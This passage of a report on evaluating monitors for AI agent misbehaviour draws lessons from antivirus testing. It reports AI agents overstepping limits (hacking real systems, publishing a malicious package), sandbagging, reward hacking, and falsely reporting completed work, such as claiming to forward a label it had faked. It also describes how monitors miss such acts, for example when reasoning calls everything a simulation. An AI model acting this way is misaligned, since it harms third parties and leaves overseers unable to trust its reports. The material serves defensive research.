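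METR's *MALT* (2025) shows how hard it is to fill a test set with found cases. MALT is a collection of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. METR wanted to use it to check whether its monitors could detect behaviour that would spoil its evaluations, mainly reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking is METR's term for bypassing a task's constraints, much like the specification gaming in earlier examples. Sandbagging means doing badly on purpose.

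| Type of transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Natural: reward hacking | 103 |
| Natural: giving up early with plenty of resources left | 32 |
| Natural: reasoning about what sort of task it is | 15 |
| Natural: other, such as noticing the evaluation | 34 |
| Prompted: sabotage, selective refusal and similar behaviour | 1,505 |
| Benign, checked by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 |

Some transcripts have more than one label. Of the 1,676 transcripts that contain any of the listed behaviours, about 90% are prompted. METR also looked for natural sandbagging, but found no examples of most types, including the most severe.

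To make the prompted cases, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways without being caught. The model often mentioned this instruction in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit the reasoning, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task", for example. METR put the reasoning from natural and benign runs through the same process so that a monitor couldn't identify the prompted cases by signs of editing. Staff checked a hundred edited transcripts and found no mistakes.

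The edited cases are still unrealistic. A model that is really sabotaging its work may not say so, and METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious. GovAI's call for more realistic synthetic attacks addresses the same weakness.

The natural cases are also biased, probably towards those that are easy to spot, because of how METR found them. Staff looked at runs with suspicious scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used some automated classification. They could easily have missed an agent that cheated its way to an ordinary score without using any of those words.

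At a false alarm rate of 5%, METR's best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The gap could be due to the behaviour, the source of the cases or the choice of model, because the reward hacking was natural, while the sandbagging came almost entirely from one model that METR had instructed to sandbag. METR couldn't easily separate these explanations, because prompting models to reward hack didn't work very well. It considers a strong result on MALT neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

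### Lying on instruction and lying under temptation

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) directly compared made and provoked cases of deception. Luikham gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a scenario and a true fact, then asked it a question about that fact. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive, either by inventing something or by leaving something out. In the spontaneous version, the prompt included an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Another language model then labelled each answer as honest or deceptive.

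These spontaneous lies are provoked cases, since Luikham designed the scenarios to tempt the model. The instructed lies are made cases. One could ask whether a model playing a liar is deceiving anyone, but that question is about how to label the cases.

Luikham trained probes on each of the two kinds of lie and tested them on both. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which average the share of lies and the share of honest answers that the probe classifies correctly. Guessing would score 0.5.

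| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.980 | 0.934 |

A developer who trained and tested a probe on instructed lies would think it was perfect, but its error rate on spontaneous lies is nearly 11%. That was the best result Luikham got from several ways of training such a probe. A probe trained on spontaneous lies performs almost as well on instructed ones. The two kinds of lie leave related but different traces in the model's activations. For invented answers, Luikham measured the similarity between them at about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score close to 0.

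The difference was much larger when a probe had to classify the type of lie. A probe trained on instructed cases correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous cases correctly identified 93% and 77%.

Some of the errors on spontaneous lies may come from wrong labels. When Luikham labelled 120 answers by hand, the labelling model's labels matched 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission. The instructed cases avoided this problem because their labels came from the instructions. Luikham also tested only one model, on scenarios that another model had written. The results are good evidence that instructed lies can make a probe look better than it is, but they don't reliably show how much better. They also don't show how either probe would do on lies that nobody provoked.

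Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on how the test attacks were produced. A tester should therefore describe where the attacks came from and report a separate miss rate for each source.

### Replaying real incidents

In a back-test, a company runs its monitors on the records of real incidents. Anthropic did this in September 2026 with three of its four break-ins. In each case, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake.

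Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems and stopped once it identified them as real.

The monitors that Anthropic replayed had not been running during the exercises. One was the company's offline monitor, a prompted model with a filter behind it. Another was the classifier that checks each action before it happens in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company also tried the classifiers that stop its customers from using Claude for hacking.

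| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions in the attack | Would have flagged the incident |
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | 55% | 7% |
| Hacking classifiers, shown only the model's actions | Flagged over 40% of turns | Over 40% | Over 40% |

Anthropic concluded that its offline monitor would probably have missed the incident it considers most worrying, which involved Mythos 5. The model kept writing in its reasoning that everything was a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic hid the reasoning from the monitor, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

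In METR's test, hiding the reasoning made the monitors worse at detecting sandbagging. The two tests don't contradict each other, because they involve different monitors and different misbehaviour. But METR's prompted agents often stated their bad intentions in their reasoning, while Mythos 5 wrote an excuse. A developer who had tested only on cases like METR's might have concluded that a monitor should always read the reasoning.

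The research model's incident shows a related weakness. Anthropic thinks the offline monitor caught it only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. A model that didn't write about the harm could have done the same damage undetected.

The successes are harder to interpret. The hacking classifiers raised an alarm within the first 7,000 tokens, while they were still processing the instructions, probably because these described a hacking exercise. Even when given only the model's actions, they flagged many turns from before it reached the internet, when it was still acting as asked. They would have stopped the exercise as well as the attacks. Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests because they flag too much.

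Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably. It had recently built them to detect escapes from test environments, and described them a month after disclosing the three incidents. This result is closer to a result on the 900 known attacks in the invented example than to one on the 100 new attacks. The failure on Mythos 5 is more informative, because a developer's prior knowledge of an attack would normally help a monitor catch it.

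A replay also can't show what would have happened after a block. If auto mode had stopped an action, the model would have tried something else, and the rest of the recorded transcript would not have happened. In what it calls limited experiments, Anthropic reran the models from some of the points where auto mode would have blocked them. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

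Three incidents is also a very small sample, and these three are similar. The same outside partner built all the exercises, and in each one the model had internet access it should not have had. Anthropic's search for more cases began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could not have found serious misbehaviour that stayed inside a closed environment. The back-test is valuable because it uses attacks that really happened, but it covers only a narrow range of attacks.

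### The provenance record

These problems are much easier to spot if the tester keeps a record of where each case came from. AMTSO asks antivirus testers to publish how they obtained, selected and validated their samples. A test of AI monitors needs the same information for each transcript. Here is how it might look for two of the cases above:

| | The Mythos 5 incident | A prompted sabotage run from the public part of MALT |
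|---|---|---|
| Origin | Found: a hacking exercise with internet access left on by mistake | Made: METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage a task |
| First-seen date | Incident disclosed on 30 July 2026; transcript public since 9 September 2026 | Public since 14 October 2025 |
| Who had access | Anthropic's staff, METR under an agreement, then anyone | METR's staff and contractors, then anyone |
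| How it was altered | Replayed once in full and once without the reasoning | METR removed the instruction and had a model edit the reasoning |

The record of each case's origin should include the model, the setting and, for a found case, the search that turned it up. If an older version of the monitor found the case, the new version will probably catch it too, and the case shouldn't count as evidence that the monitor can find what people miss.

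An altered case needs two dates, one for the original attack and one for the altered version. If a tester alters 2017 ransomware today, the file is new but its method is years old. The case would look newer than it is if the record had only the later date.

Whether a case is held-out depends on who has had access to it, which should include any company whose hosted model has processed the transcript. Anthropic's staff could study the Mythos 5 transcript before anyone else, so it can't serve as an unseen attack for monitors they built afterwards. Since September 2026, it can't serve as one for any other developer's new monitors either. METR kept 3,740 of MALT's transcripts private partly to keep them held-out.

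A tester who alters transcripts should keep the originals and record exactly what changed, including any instruction the monitor doesn't see. They can also make the same kind of edits to some benign transcripts, as METR did. If the monitor flags more of these after editing than before, it is reacting to the editing.

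## Deciding which test cases are really misbehaviour

A tester can know exactly where a transcript came from and still mislabel it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 transcripts labelled as attacks are harmless. A perfect monitor flags only the 970 real attacks, so the tester records 30 misses. The opposite mistake inflates the false alarm rate. If 10 of 5,000 transcripts labelled as benign are really attacks, the perfect monitor flags those too and appears to have a false alarm rate of 0.2%.

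Labelling errors distort the results of good monitors most. If a monitor actually misses 1% of attacks, about three quarters of its recorded misses on this test set would be labelling errors, and its developers could waste weeks trying to fix them.

Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking, as broken files could have done in the Consumer Reports test. Košinár, Malcho and colleagues, in *AV Testing Exposed*, a paper for ESET, give a formula for the effect:

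measured detection = *R* × (1 − *B*) + *J* × *B*

Here *R* is the product's true detection rate, *B* is the share of junk in the test set, and *J* is the share of junk that the product flags. In their example, 8% of the files are junk. One scanner detects 99% of real malware and flags 10% of the junk, while a cruder one detects 95% and flags 80%:

careful scanner: 0.99 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 91.9%

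cruder scanner: 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.80 × 0.08 = 93.8%

The cruder scanner scores higher once junk exceeds about 5.4% of the files. Košinár and colleagues report that unsuitable files often made up more than a tenth of a collection, though they worked for a vendor with its own complaints about tests. A tester who knows *B* and *J* can solve the formula for *R*, but anyone who knows which files are junk would do better to remove them. The formula is more useful when the tester has checked only a random sample and wants to estimate how much junk in the remaining files distorts the score.

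### How antivirus testers check their samples

Running each file on an unprotected machine exposes most of the broken ones. AMTSO also asks testers to identify files that do harm only under certain conditions, which may look harmless on the tester's machine. Files presumed clean need the same care. AMTSO's *Guidelines to False Positive Testing* (2016) mentions several cases of programs that were already infected when their makers signed and released them.

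AMTSO particularly encourages testers to recheck every apparent miss and false alarm. This is an efficient way to find errors, since a good product and a correct label should usually agree. Vendors help by disputing results. Košinár and colleagues complain that testers rely too much on these disputes, running the products on unchecked files and leaving the vendors to prove which files don't belong in the test.

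Rechecking only the apparent errors also biases the result. If a scanner flags a harmless file that the tester has labelled as malware, the file counts as a detection. Nobody rechecks it, and the vendor has no reason to complain. The tester should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the product's verdict matched the label.

### The same program can be harmless or harmful

Some labels depend on more than the file, as with the program that records keystrokes. AMTSO's example is a remote-access program, which lets someone control a computer from elsewhere. Flagging it is a false alarm if the user installed it knowingly, but arguably correct if malware installed it secretly to let an intruder in. The tester therefore has to consider how the program was installed when labelling it.

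Whether an alarm is correct can also depend on its wording. If a product reports an advertising program as adware, AMTSO counts the report as correct, but if the product reports it as a virus, AMTSO counts a false alarm. AMTSO suggests asking the vendor whether a doubtful detection was deliberate, because vendors have different policies on such programs.

Whether most actions of AI agents count as misbehaviour depends on context. Deleting a database is routine maintenance if the user asked for it, but seriously harmful otherwise. In the hacking exercises that Anthropic replayed, the agent was allowed to attack the fictional target but not to use the same attack on the real company with a similar name. Labellers therefore need to see the agent's instructions and permissions, and often a record of what happened afterwards.

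The people labelling test cases may need more information than the monitor gets. If a monitor reads only the agent's actions and flags a deletion that the user had requested, the alarm is false, even though the monitor had no access to the request. In practice, the company using the monitor would have to deal with that alarm.

### Labels copied from other detectors

Checking cases by hand is slow, so testers may be tempted to use other detectors' verdicts as labels. In 2010 Kaspersky showed that false verdicts can spread from one detector to others. Its staff created 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them to their own product, and repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, reports that ten days later up to 14 other vendors were flagging the ten marked files. A German computer magazine had earlier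 tried the same with a single file, and within months more than 20 scanners were flagging it.

Not all of this was copying. ESET's blog post *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (WeLiveSecurity, 2010) points out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky conceded that aggressive heuristics probably explained some detections. It didn't report how many vendors flagged the ten unmarked files, which would have helped to separate copying from heuristics. Kaspersky's own product had the same weakness. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* describes a harmless file that Panda flagged on purpose so that customers could check that their cloud scanner was working. Kaspersky flagged it too within days.

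Copying other scanners' detections helped vendors in tests because most testers could check only some of their samples. They classified the rest by how reliable the source was and by what other scanners had flagged. If other scanners had wrongly flagged a harmless file, a vendor that correctly ignored it could lose a point. Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement by researchers from Kaspersky and ESET, recommended using small sets of properly checked samples instead.

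Many researchers went on using VirusTotal for labels. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers that did so. In 104 of them, the researchers looked up each file only once, and in 50 they called a file malicious if even one scanner flagged it.

To see how stable such labels are, Zhu and colleagues had 65 scanners rescan 14,423 new files every day for over a year. Under the one-scanner rule, 41.6% of the files counted as malicious on some days and benign on others. Requiring two scanners to agree cut this to 3.1%. However, *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, reports that requiring more scanners to agree makes the "malicious" labels more reliable but misses much more of the malware.

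A stable label can still be wrong, because the scanners' labels aren't independent. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six scanners that gave nearly identical labels to about 98% of the files, so six matching labels from that group are little more evidence than one. They also disguised two harmless programs, a sorting routine and a text editor, with tools that both malware authors and legitimate companies use. About three quarters of the scanners flagged at least some of the 80 resulting files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them.

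Family labels have the same problem. *AndroTruth* (2025) found that about 19% of the family labels in the widely used Drebin collection changed when the files were scanned again. A tester who uses such labels to decide whether an attack belongs to a new family may report its result in the wrong category.

### When a similar AI model writes the labels

Tests of AI monitors often take their labels from another language model, and those labels can be biased. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this bias on ordinary test questions. A model grading others gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This effect was especially strong for models from the same provider as the grader. The grader gave too little credit to models better than itself.

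A made-up example shows how this could distort a test of monitors. A labelling model wrongly labels 20 of 100 real attacks as benign. Monitor A, built on a similar model, misses the same 20 and five others. Monitor B also misses the other five but catches ten of the 20.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| True miss rate | 25% | 15% |
| Measured miss rate | 5 ÷ 80 = 6% | 5 ÷ 80 = 6% |
| Correct alarms recorded as false | 0 | 10 |

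Monitor B is clearly better, but on this test it looks worse.

Using several models as labellers helps only if they make different mistakes. The jury in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) consists of three OpenAI models, which may agree for the same reason as the group of six virus scanners. The paper sensibly also compares the jury's labels with human labels.

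Statistical checks don't easily catch shared mistakes. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a comparison of AI safety across countries, flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations and found that the ranking of models barely changed. It notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias, and a blind spot shared by the monitor and the labeller is a systematic bias. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct an AI judge's measured error rates when the rates of human error are known. But the correction assumes that, on any given case, the judge's mistakes are independent of the human's, and two similar models would violate that assumption.

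### Strategy, reflex or role-play

So far the difficulty has been that labellers get cases wrong. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that for one important kind of misbehaviour, even careful experts can't yet be confident of the right answer. This is strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector for it requires clearly deceptive examples and clearly honest ones, and Smith and colleagues say the field lacks such examples.

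Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play is somewhere in between. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining works.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained on biased data to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but they would need further experiments to find out.

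The model may also be playing a part. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely replied that everything was secure, but it surrounded the reply with descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The answer is dishonest under MASK's rules, though if Gemini took the prompt as a request for fiction, it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. When asked, larger and newer models mostly said that MASK's prompts were unlikely to be real instructions, although the question itself may have made them suspicious.

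Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. A labeller who knows the truth would label Gemini's later claims to be Qwen as lies, but Gemini may have sincerely believed them. It was hard to talk out of these claims, whereas it almost always dropped its role in a MASK scenario when told to stop role-playing. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which makes it less likely that Gemini was merely obeying the prompt.

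### Five ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each useful but insufficient alone.

A tester can label a case as deceptive when the model states its plan to deceive in its written reasoning, and accept such labels as sound for current models. But any deception the model doesn't write about would then be labelled benign, so the test couldn't distinguish a monitor that detects deception from one that only detects words about deception. Future models may also reason less openly.

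Another option is to train a model to hold a known belief and then lie about it. The tester still has to show that the training changed the model's belief as well as its answers, which is especially hard if the model has also learned to hide what it believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* (AISI, 2026) that many existing models of this type fail this check, which makes earlier results hard to interpret. They trained 13 new models and confirmed the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on this trained lying than on lies that a prompt had asked for. Checking the written reasoning makes the labels more reliable, but it depends on the models reasoning openly.

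Testers could instead study deception in ordinary use, where an agent's actions give better evidence of its beliefs than a single answer does. But real sessions also allow more innocent explanations for apparent deception, and Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in ordinary use.

A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody can check this without examples of strategic deception. A company is unlikely to pause a product because of an alarm from an unvalidated detector.

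The remaining workaround is to look for statements that the model believes to be false. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and the labeller needn't decide what the model was trying to achieve. But the labeller still has to know what the model believes, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs again make labelling difficult.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to label test cases correctly. Hopkins and colleagues asked models a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. For one type of flattery, 46% changed. Models sometimes change an answer at random, and the original method had counted every random change towards the user's opinion as flattery. Hopkins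 and colleagues write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

### Labelling what the system did

The best reply to Smith and colleagues is to label test cases by what the system observably did, without reference to its beliefs or intentions. They suggest in a footnote that this approach may be more fruitful, though the resulting detector would no longer strictly be a deception detector.

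*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to it. It gives an agent the relevant facts and checks whether the agent's report misrepresents them. For example, if a tool reports that a file doesn't exist and the agent says it has downloaded the file, the labeller can compare the two. An AI judge's labels matched the combined verdict of five volunteers on 97 of 100 cases. That is encouraging, but 100 cases is a small sample, and the judge was a Claude model that also graded three other Claude models.

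Observable distortion can include more than false statements. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) splits the information given to a model into single facts, then checks whether the response omits, distorts, evades or obscures each one. This catches an advertisement that contains only true sentences but leaves out the most important fact.

For most company monitors this is the right target. A company needs to know that an agent has deleted a database or invented a test result, whatever the agent intended. But the tester can't then distinguish deliberate misbehaviour from mistakes. An agent that deliberately does badly on a test produces the same observable result as one that can't do any better, and a model that is only planning to deceive hasn't yet done anything to label. If a probe does well on cases labelled this way, its developer can say that it detects false reports, but not that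 it detects the intention to deceive.

Comparing behaviour under different incentives recovers some of this information, and *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey, lists it among the ways to measure strategic deception. Xu and colleagues ran each task with and without an inducement such as a threat or a reward. On tasks with tools, the inducement raised GPT 5.6-Sol's rate of deceptive reports from 2.2% to 36.8%, so inability can't explain most of the deceptive reports made under it. On long tasks, Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 58.3% to 83.3%. Because the model was so often deceptive without the inducement, these rates don't show which of its deceptive runs were a response to it. The comparison provides evidence about a model's tendencies but doesn't label individual transcripts.

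### A labelling procedure

The tester starts with a written definition that two people can apply the same way. For example, "The agent reports that it completed a step, and the tool log shows that it did not" is much better than "The agent deceives the user", which leaves each labeller to guess at motives. The definition should also cover likely borderline cases, such as an agent that corrects its report a minute later. If the tester changes the definition halfway through, the labellers have to recheck the earlier cases.

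Two labellers then use the full record to label each case independently, without seeing the monitor's score. At least one should be a person. If the other is an AI model, it should come from a different family than the monitor.

The tester should measure how often they agree, allowing for chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

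If two labellers each call 95% of the transcripts benign, they will agree on 90.5% by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, κ is only 0.47. The two experts who labelled 600 responses for Cai and colleagues reached a κ of 0.84, which is high. A low κ usually means that the definition of misbehaviour needs work.

The labellers can discuss their disagreements, since some will come from slips, such as overlooking a line in a log. They shouldn't force a verdict on the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* labels cases "uncertain" when the material doesn't support a reliable judgment, and leaves them out of the scores. This removed five of 59 responses for one model. Dropping such cases, as Yang and colleagues also did, makes the labels cleaner but probably makes the test easier, because cases that divide experts are likely to confuse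 monitors too.

It is better to keep the disputed cases in a category of their own and publish the results with and without them. Suppose the labellers agree on 240 attacks and 1,000 benign cases and can't settle another 25. The monitor flags 204 of the attacks, 10 of the benign cases and 10 of the disputed ones:

| Disputed cases | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 36 ÷ 240 = 15% | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1.0% |
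| Counted as attacks | 51 ÷ 265 = 19% | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1.0% |
| Counted as benign | 36 ÷ 240 = 15% | 20 ÷ 1,025 = 2.0% |

The 25 disputed cases are only 2% of the test set, but counting them as benign nearly doubles the false alarm rate. A company that can handle alarms on only 1% of its benign traffic would want to read those 25 transcripts before it bought the monitor.

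## False alarms and how to compare monitors fairly

In May 2009 AV-Comparatives published a frozen test of 16 antivirus products. Avira detected the most new malware "by some margin", according to Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009), but the lab gave it only the second-highest award because it raised so many false alarms. Microsoft, Kaspersky and ESET got the highest. Microsoft put its own detection rate at 60%, the second best in the test, and said it had the fewest false alarms. In November Avira again detected the most, but it and five other products lost an award level for false alarms, according to Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009).

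A tester has to penalise false alarms. Otherwise, a detector that flags everything would catch every unseen attack and score 100% in any frozen test that contained only malware, even though no customer could use it.

### Should every false alarm count the same?

In 2013, AV-Comparatives lowered a product's award by one level for 16 to 50 false alarms and by two levels for 51 to 100. Nine of the 20 products in that year's March test lost a level. One of them, Symantec's Norton, had the lowest detection rate and fell to the bottom rating.

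Symantec had argued for years that simply counting false alarms is misleading, because a false alarm on a program with 50 users does less harm than one on a program with a million. In *Microsoft Outperforms Symantec in Antivirus Test*, Rubenking (2013) estimated how many people each product's false alarms could have affected. AV-Comparatives had sorted the wrongly flagged files into five levels by their likely number of users, and Rubenking assumed 50 users for a file at the lowest level and ten times as many at each level above. By this estimate, false alarms from Symantec's Norton could have affected 13,750 people. McAfee's product had 15 false alarms, one too few for a penalty, but they could have affected almost 16 times as many people as Norton's. Emsisoft had the most false alarms, 38, but they could have affected fewer people than Sophos's six.

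A few files can change the estimate substantially, because one false alarm at the highest level counts as much as 10,000 at the lowest. Symantec also had an obvious interest in the argument. Borgia, replying for the company in *Beyond the Headlines*, agreed that the treatment of false alarms was a shortcoming, but complained more about testing a file scanner with the product's other layers turned off.

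AMTSO had agreed with Symantec in 2010. Under its guidelines, testers should weigh each false alarm by how critical the file is, how many people have it, and how easily they can undo the damage. Deleting a file that Windows needs to start is much worse than deleting a template, and users can download a deleted program again but may never recover a lost photograph. AMTSO also suggests considering how fast the vendor corrects the mistake and where it happens. Blocking a system file in an email does much less harm than blocking it on the computer that runs it.

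Getting the weights right is difficult. In March 2010 Andreas Clementi of AV-Comparatives sent seven vendors the hashes of 11 harmless files and asked how common and how important each file was. The vendors spent between 20 minutes and six hours on the task. They judged prevalence correctly for four to nine files and importance for only one to four, partly because some vendors couldn't rate importance at all. Clementi also looked the files up in four vendors' own usage databases. Three were accurate for nine files each, and the fourth for one. One database showed several hundred thousand users for an IKEA furniture planner, while another showed seven.

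One of the 11 files belonged to a German encyclopedia program, and one vendor had rated the file's importance as very low. After a scanner quarantined the file, the program would not run until the user re-entered the serial number, even with the file restored. Clementi had lost the number and could no longer use the €100 program.

AV-Comparatives still doesn't weight false alarms by how many people use the file. In *Details of False Alarms* (2026), on its March 2026 test, the lab lists each file's estimated prevalence for information only and says a product shouldn't flag any clean file, however few people use it. It tolerates ten false alarms before it lowers a rating, down from 15 in its *Anti-Virus Comparative* (2013). It counts several alarms on one application as one and drops files that nobody seems to use any more. It rejects most of the vendors' excuses, for example that a program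 is too new, exists only in Chinese, or must be malware because other scanners flag it.

*False Alarm Test September 2022* (2022) contains AV-Comparatives' best argument. False alarms usually come from general rules, and a rule that wrongly flags an obscure file may later flag an important one. By this reasoning, a false alarm on an obscure file is a warning about the rule, and it is only luck that few people use the file.

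False alarm counts in March 2026 ranged from two for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda. A product's count can change a great deal between tests. Microsoft's fell from 19 in September 2022 to three in March 2026, while ESET's rose from none to 16. Panda had the most false alarms in both tests.

Some testers use weights. SE Labs' *How to test for 'false positives'* describes giving a product two points for allowing a harmless program and taking away two for condemning and blocking it, then multiplying the result by a number that is larger for common programs. A product that asks the user what to do scores somewhere in between.

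Part of this dispute does not arise when testing AI monitors. An antivirus tester's clean set typically holds one copy of each file, so a rare program counts as much as a popular one. If someone testing a monitor draws benign transcripts at random from a company's traffic, common kinds of work appear more often than rare ones, and the false alarm rate already reflects prevalence. The tester still has to consider the harm each alarm does. An alarm that sends a transcript for review takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, but one that stops an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database broken. It makes sense to report these two kinds of false alarm separately and let readers decide how to weight them.

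### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs a monitor on a million transcripts, ten of which contain attacks. If the monitor detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts, it will catch about nine attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Benign cases | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

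Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms are real, or 0.9%. In general, if *p* is the share of transcripts that contain attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = *p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

People tend to ignore *p*, the base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the consequences for programs that search computer logs for break-ins. In its example, an office produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. With a detector that catches every break-in, about two thirds of alarms are real if the false alarm rate is 0.001%, but only about 2% are real if it is 0.1%.

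Axelsson worried most about the people who answer the alarms. He found no experiments on computer security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. They will then ignore real warnings too, so a high false alarm rate can lower the detection rate of the whole system.

With attacks this rare, a better detection rate barely helps the reviewers. If the monitor in the example caught all ten attacks, 1.0% of its alarms would be real, up from 0.9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise the share to about 8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one benign transcript in 110,000.

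The base rate here is invented, and milder misbehaviour is much more common. If one transcript in 1,000 contained an attack, the same monitor would raise 900 real alarms and 999 false ones. A team of reviewers could handle that.

The problem is easy to miss in testing because test sets contain a far higher share of attacks than real use does. In the earlier invented test, where the monitor had 93% detection and a 1% false alarm rate, 95% of the alarms were real. If the same monitor checked a million transcripts containing ten attacks, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real. The miss rate and the false alarm rate don't depend on the share of attacks in the test set, but precision and the F1 score do. A tester who reports precision should calculate it for a realistic base rate.

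Reviewers can rarely read every alarm. If they picked 50 of the 1,009 at random, they would find 0.45 real attacks on average. They would find more by starting with the highest scores, if real attacks tend to score higher than false alarms. A tester can check this by mixing a few attacks into a large sample of ordinary traffic and counting how many score in the top 50.

### Comparing monitors at the same false alarm rate

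The 2009 results don't show whether Avira was better than Microsoft at recognising new malware. Avira may simply have been readier to raise an alarm. AI monitors have the same trade-off, as *AutoMonitor-Bench* found, but with most of them a tester can adjust the threshold and remove the difference. Here are two invented monitors:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at the developer's threshold | 90% | 75% |
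| False alarm rate at that threshold | 2% | 0.1% |
| Detection rate with false alarms held at 0.1% | 55% | 75% |

Monitor A catches more attacks than monitor B only because monitor A's developer allowed it 20 times as many false alarms. At the same false alarm rate, monitor B catches considerably more.

The ranking can also depend on which false-alarm rate the tester picks. Monitor A might well do better at 2%, so a tester who chose the rate after seeing the results could make either monitor the winner. The tester should announce the rate beforehand, or announce two or three and publish the results for all of them.

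A sensible false alarm rate depends on how many alarms the company's staff can read. If the company has 200,000 sessions a day and staff can read 200 alarms a day, the rate is 0.1%. Researchers often allow far higher rates. METR's 5% would produce about 50,000 false alarms in a million transcripts, and the 10% ceiling that Pramod and colleagues used would allow about 100,000. Such rates may be acceptable for a cheap first monitor with a better one behind it, but not for a monitor whose alarms go straight to people.

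To set each monitor's threshold, the tester runs the monitor on a collection of benign cases and sorts the scores. With 100,000 cases and a target false alarm rate of 0.1%, the tester puts the threshold just below the 100th highest score. The tester then runs the monitor on the attacks and on a second collection of benign cases. The second collection is needed to measure the false alarm rate because the threshold was chosen to meet the target on the first.

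Some monitors can't be set to the target false alarm rate. For example, a monitor that scores transcripts from 1 to 10 may flag 0.4% of benign transcripts at a threshold of 8 and 3% at a threshold of 7, with no threshold that gives a rate in between. A monitor that answers only yes or no has a single false alarm rate. In either case, the tester can choose a rate that the less flexible monitor can reach and set the other monitor to match it.

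### A high AUROC with few attacks caught

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of why the rate matters. The researchers gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and put them under pressure, for instance with a notice that threatened the agent's future use. One agent had to forward the return label for a cabinet but couldn't read the attachment. It created a text file with the original filename, sent it, and told the user that it had forwarded the printable label.

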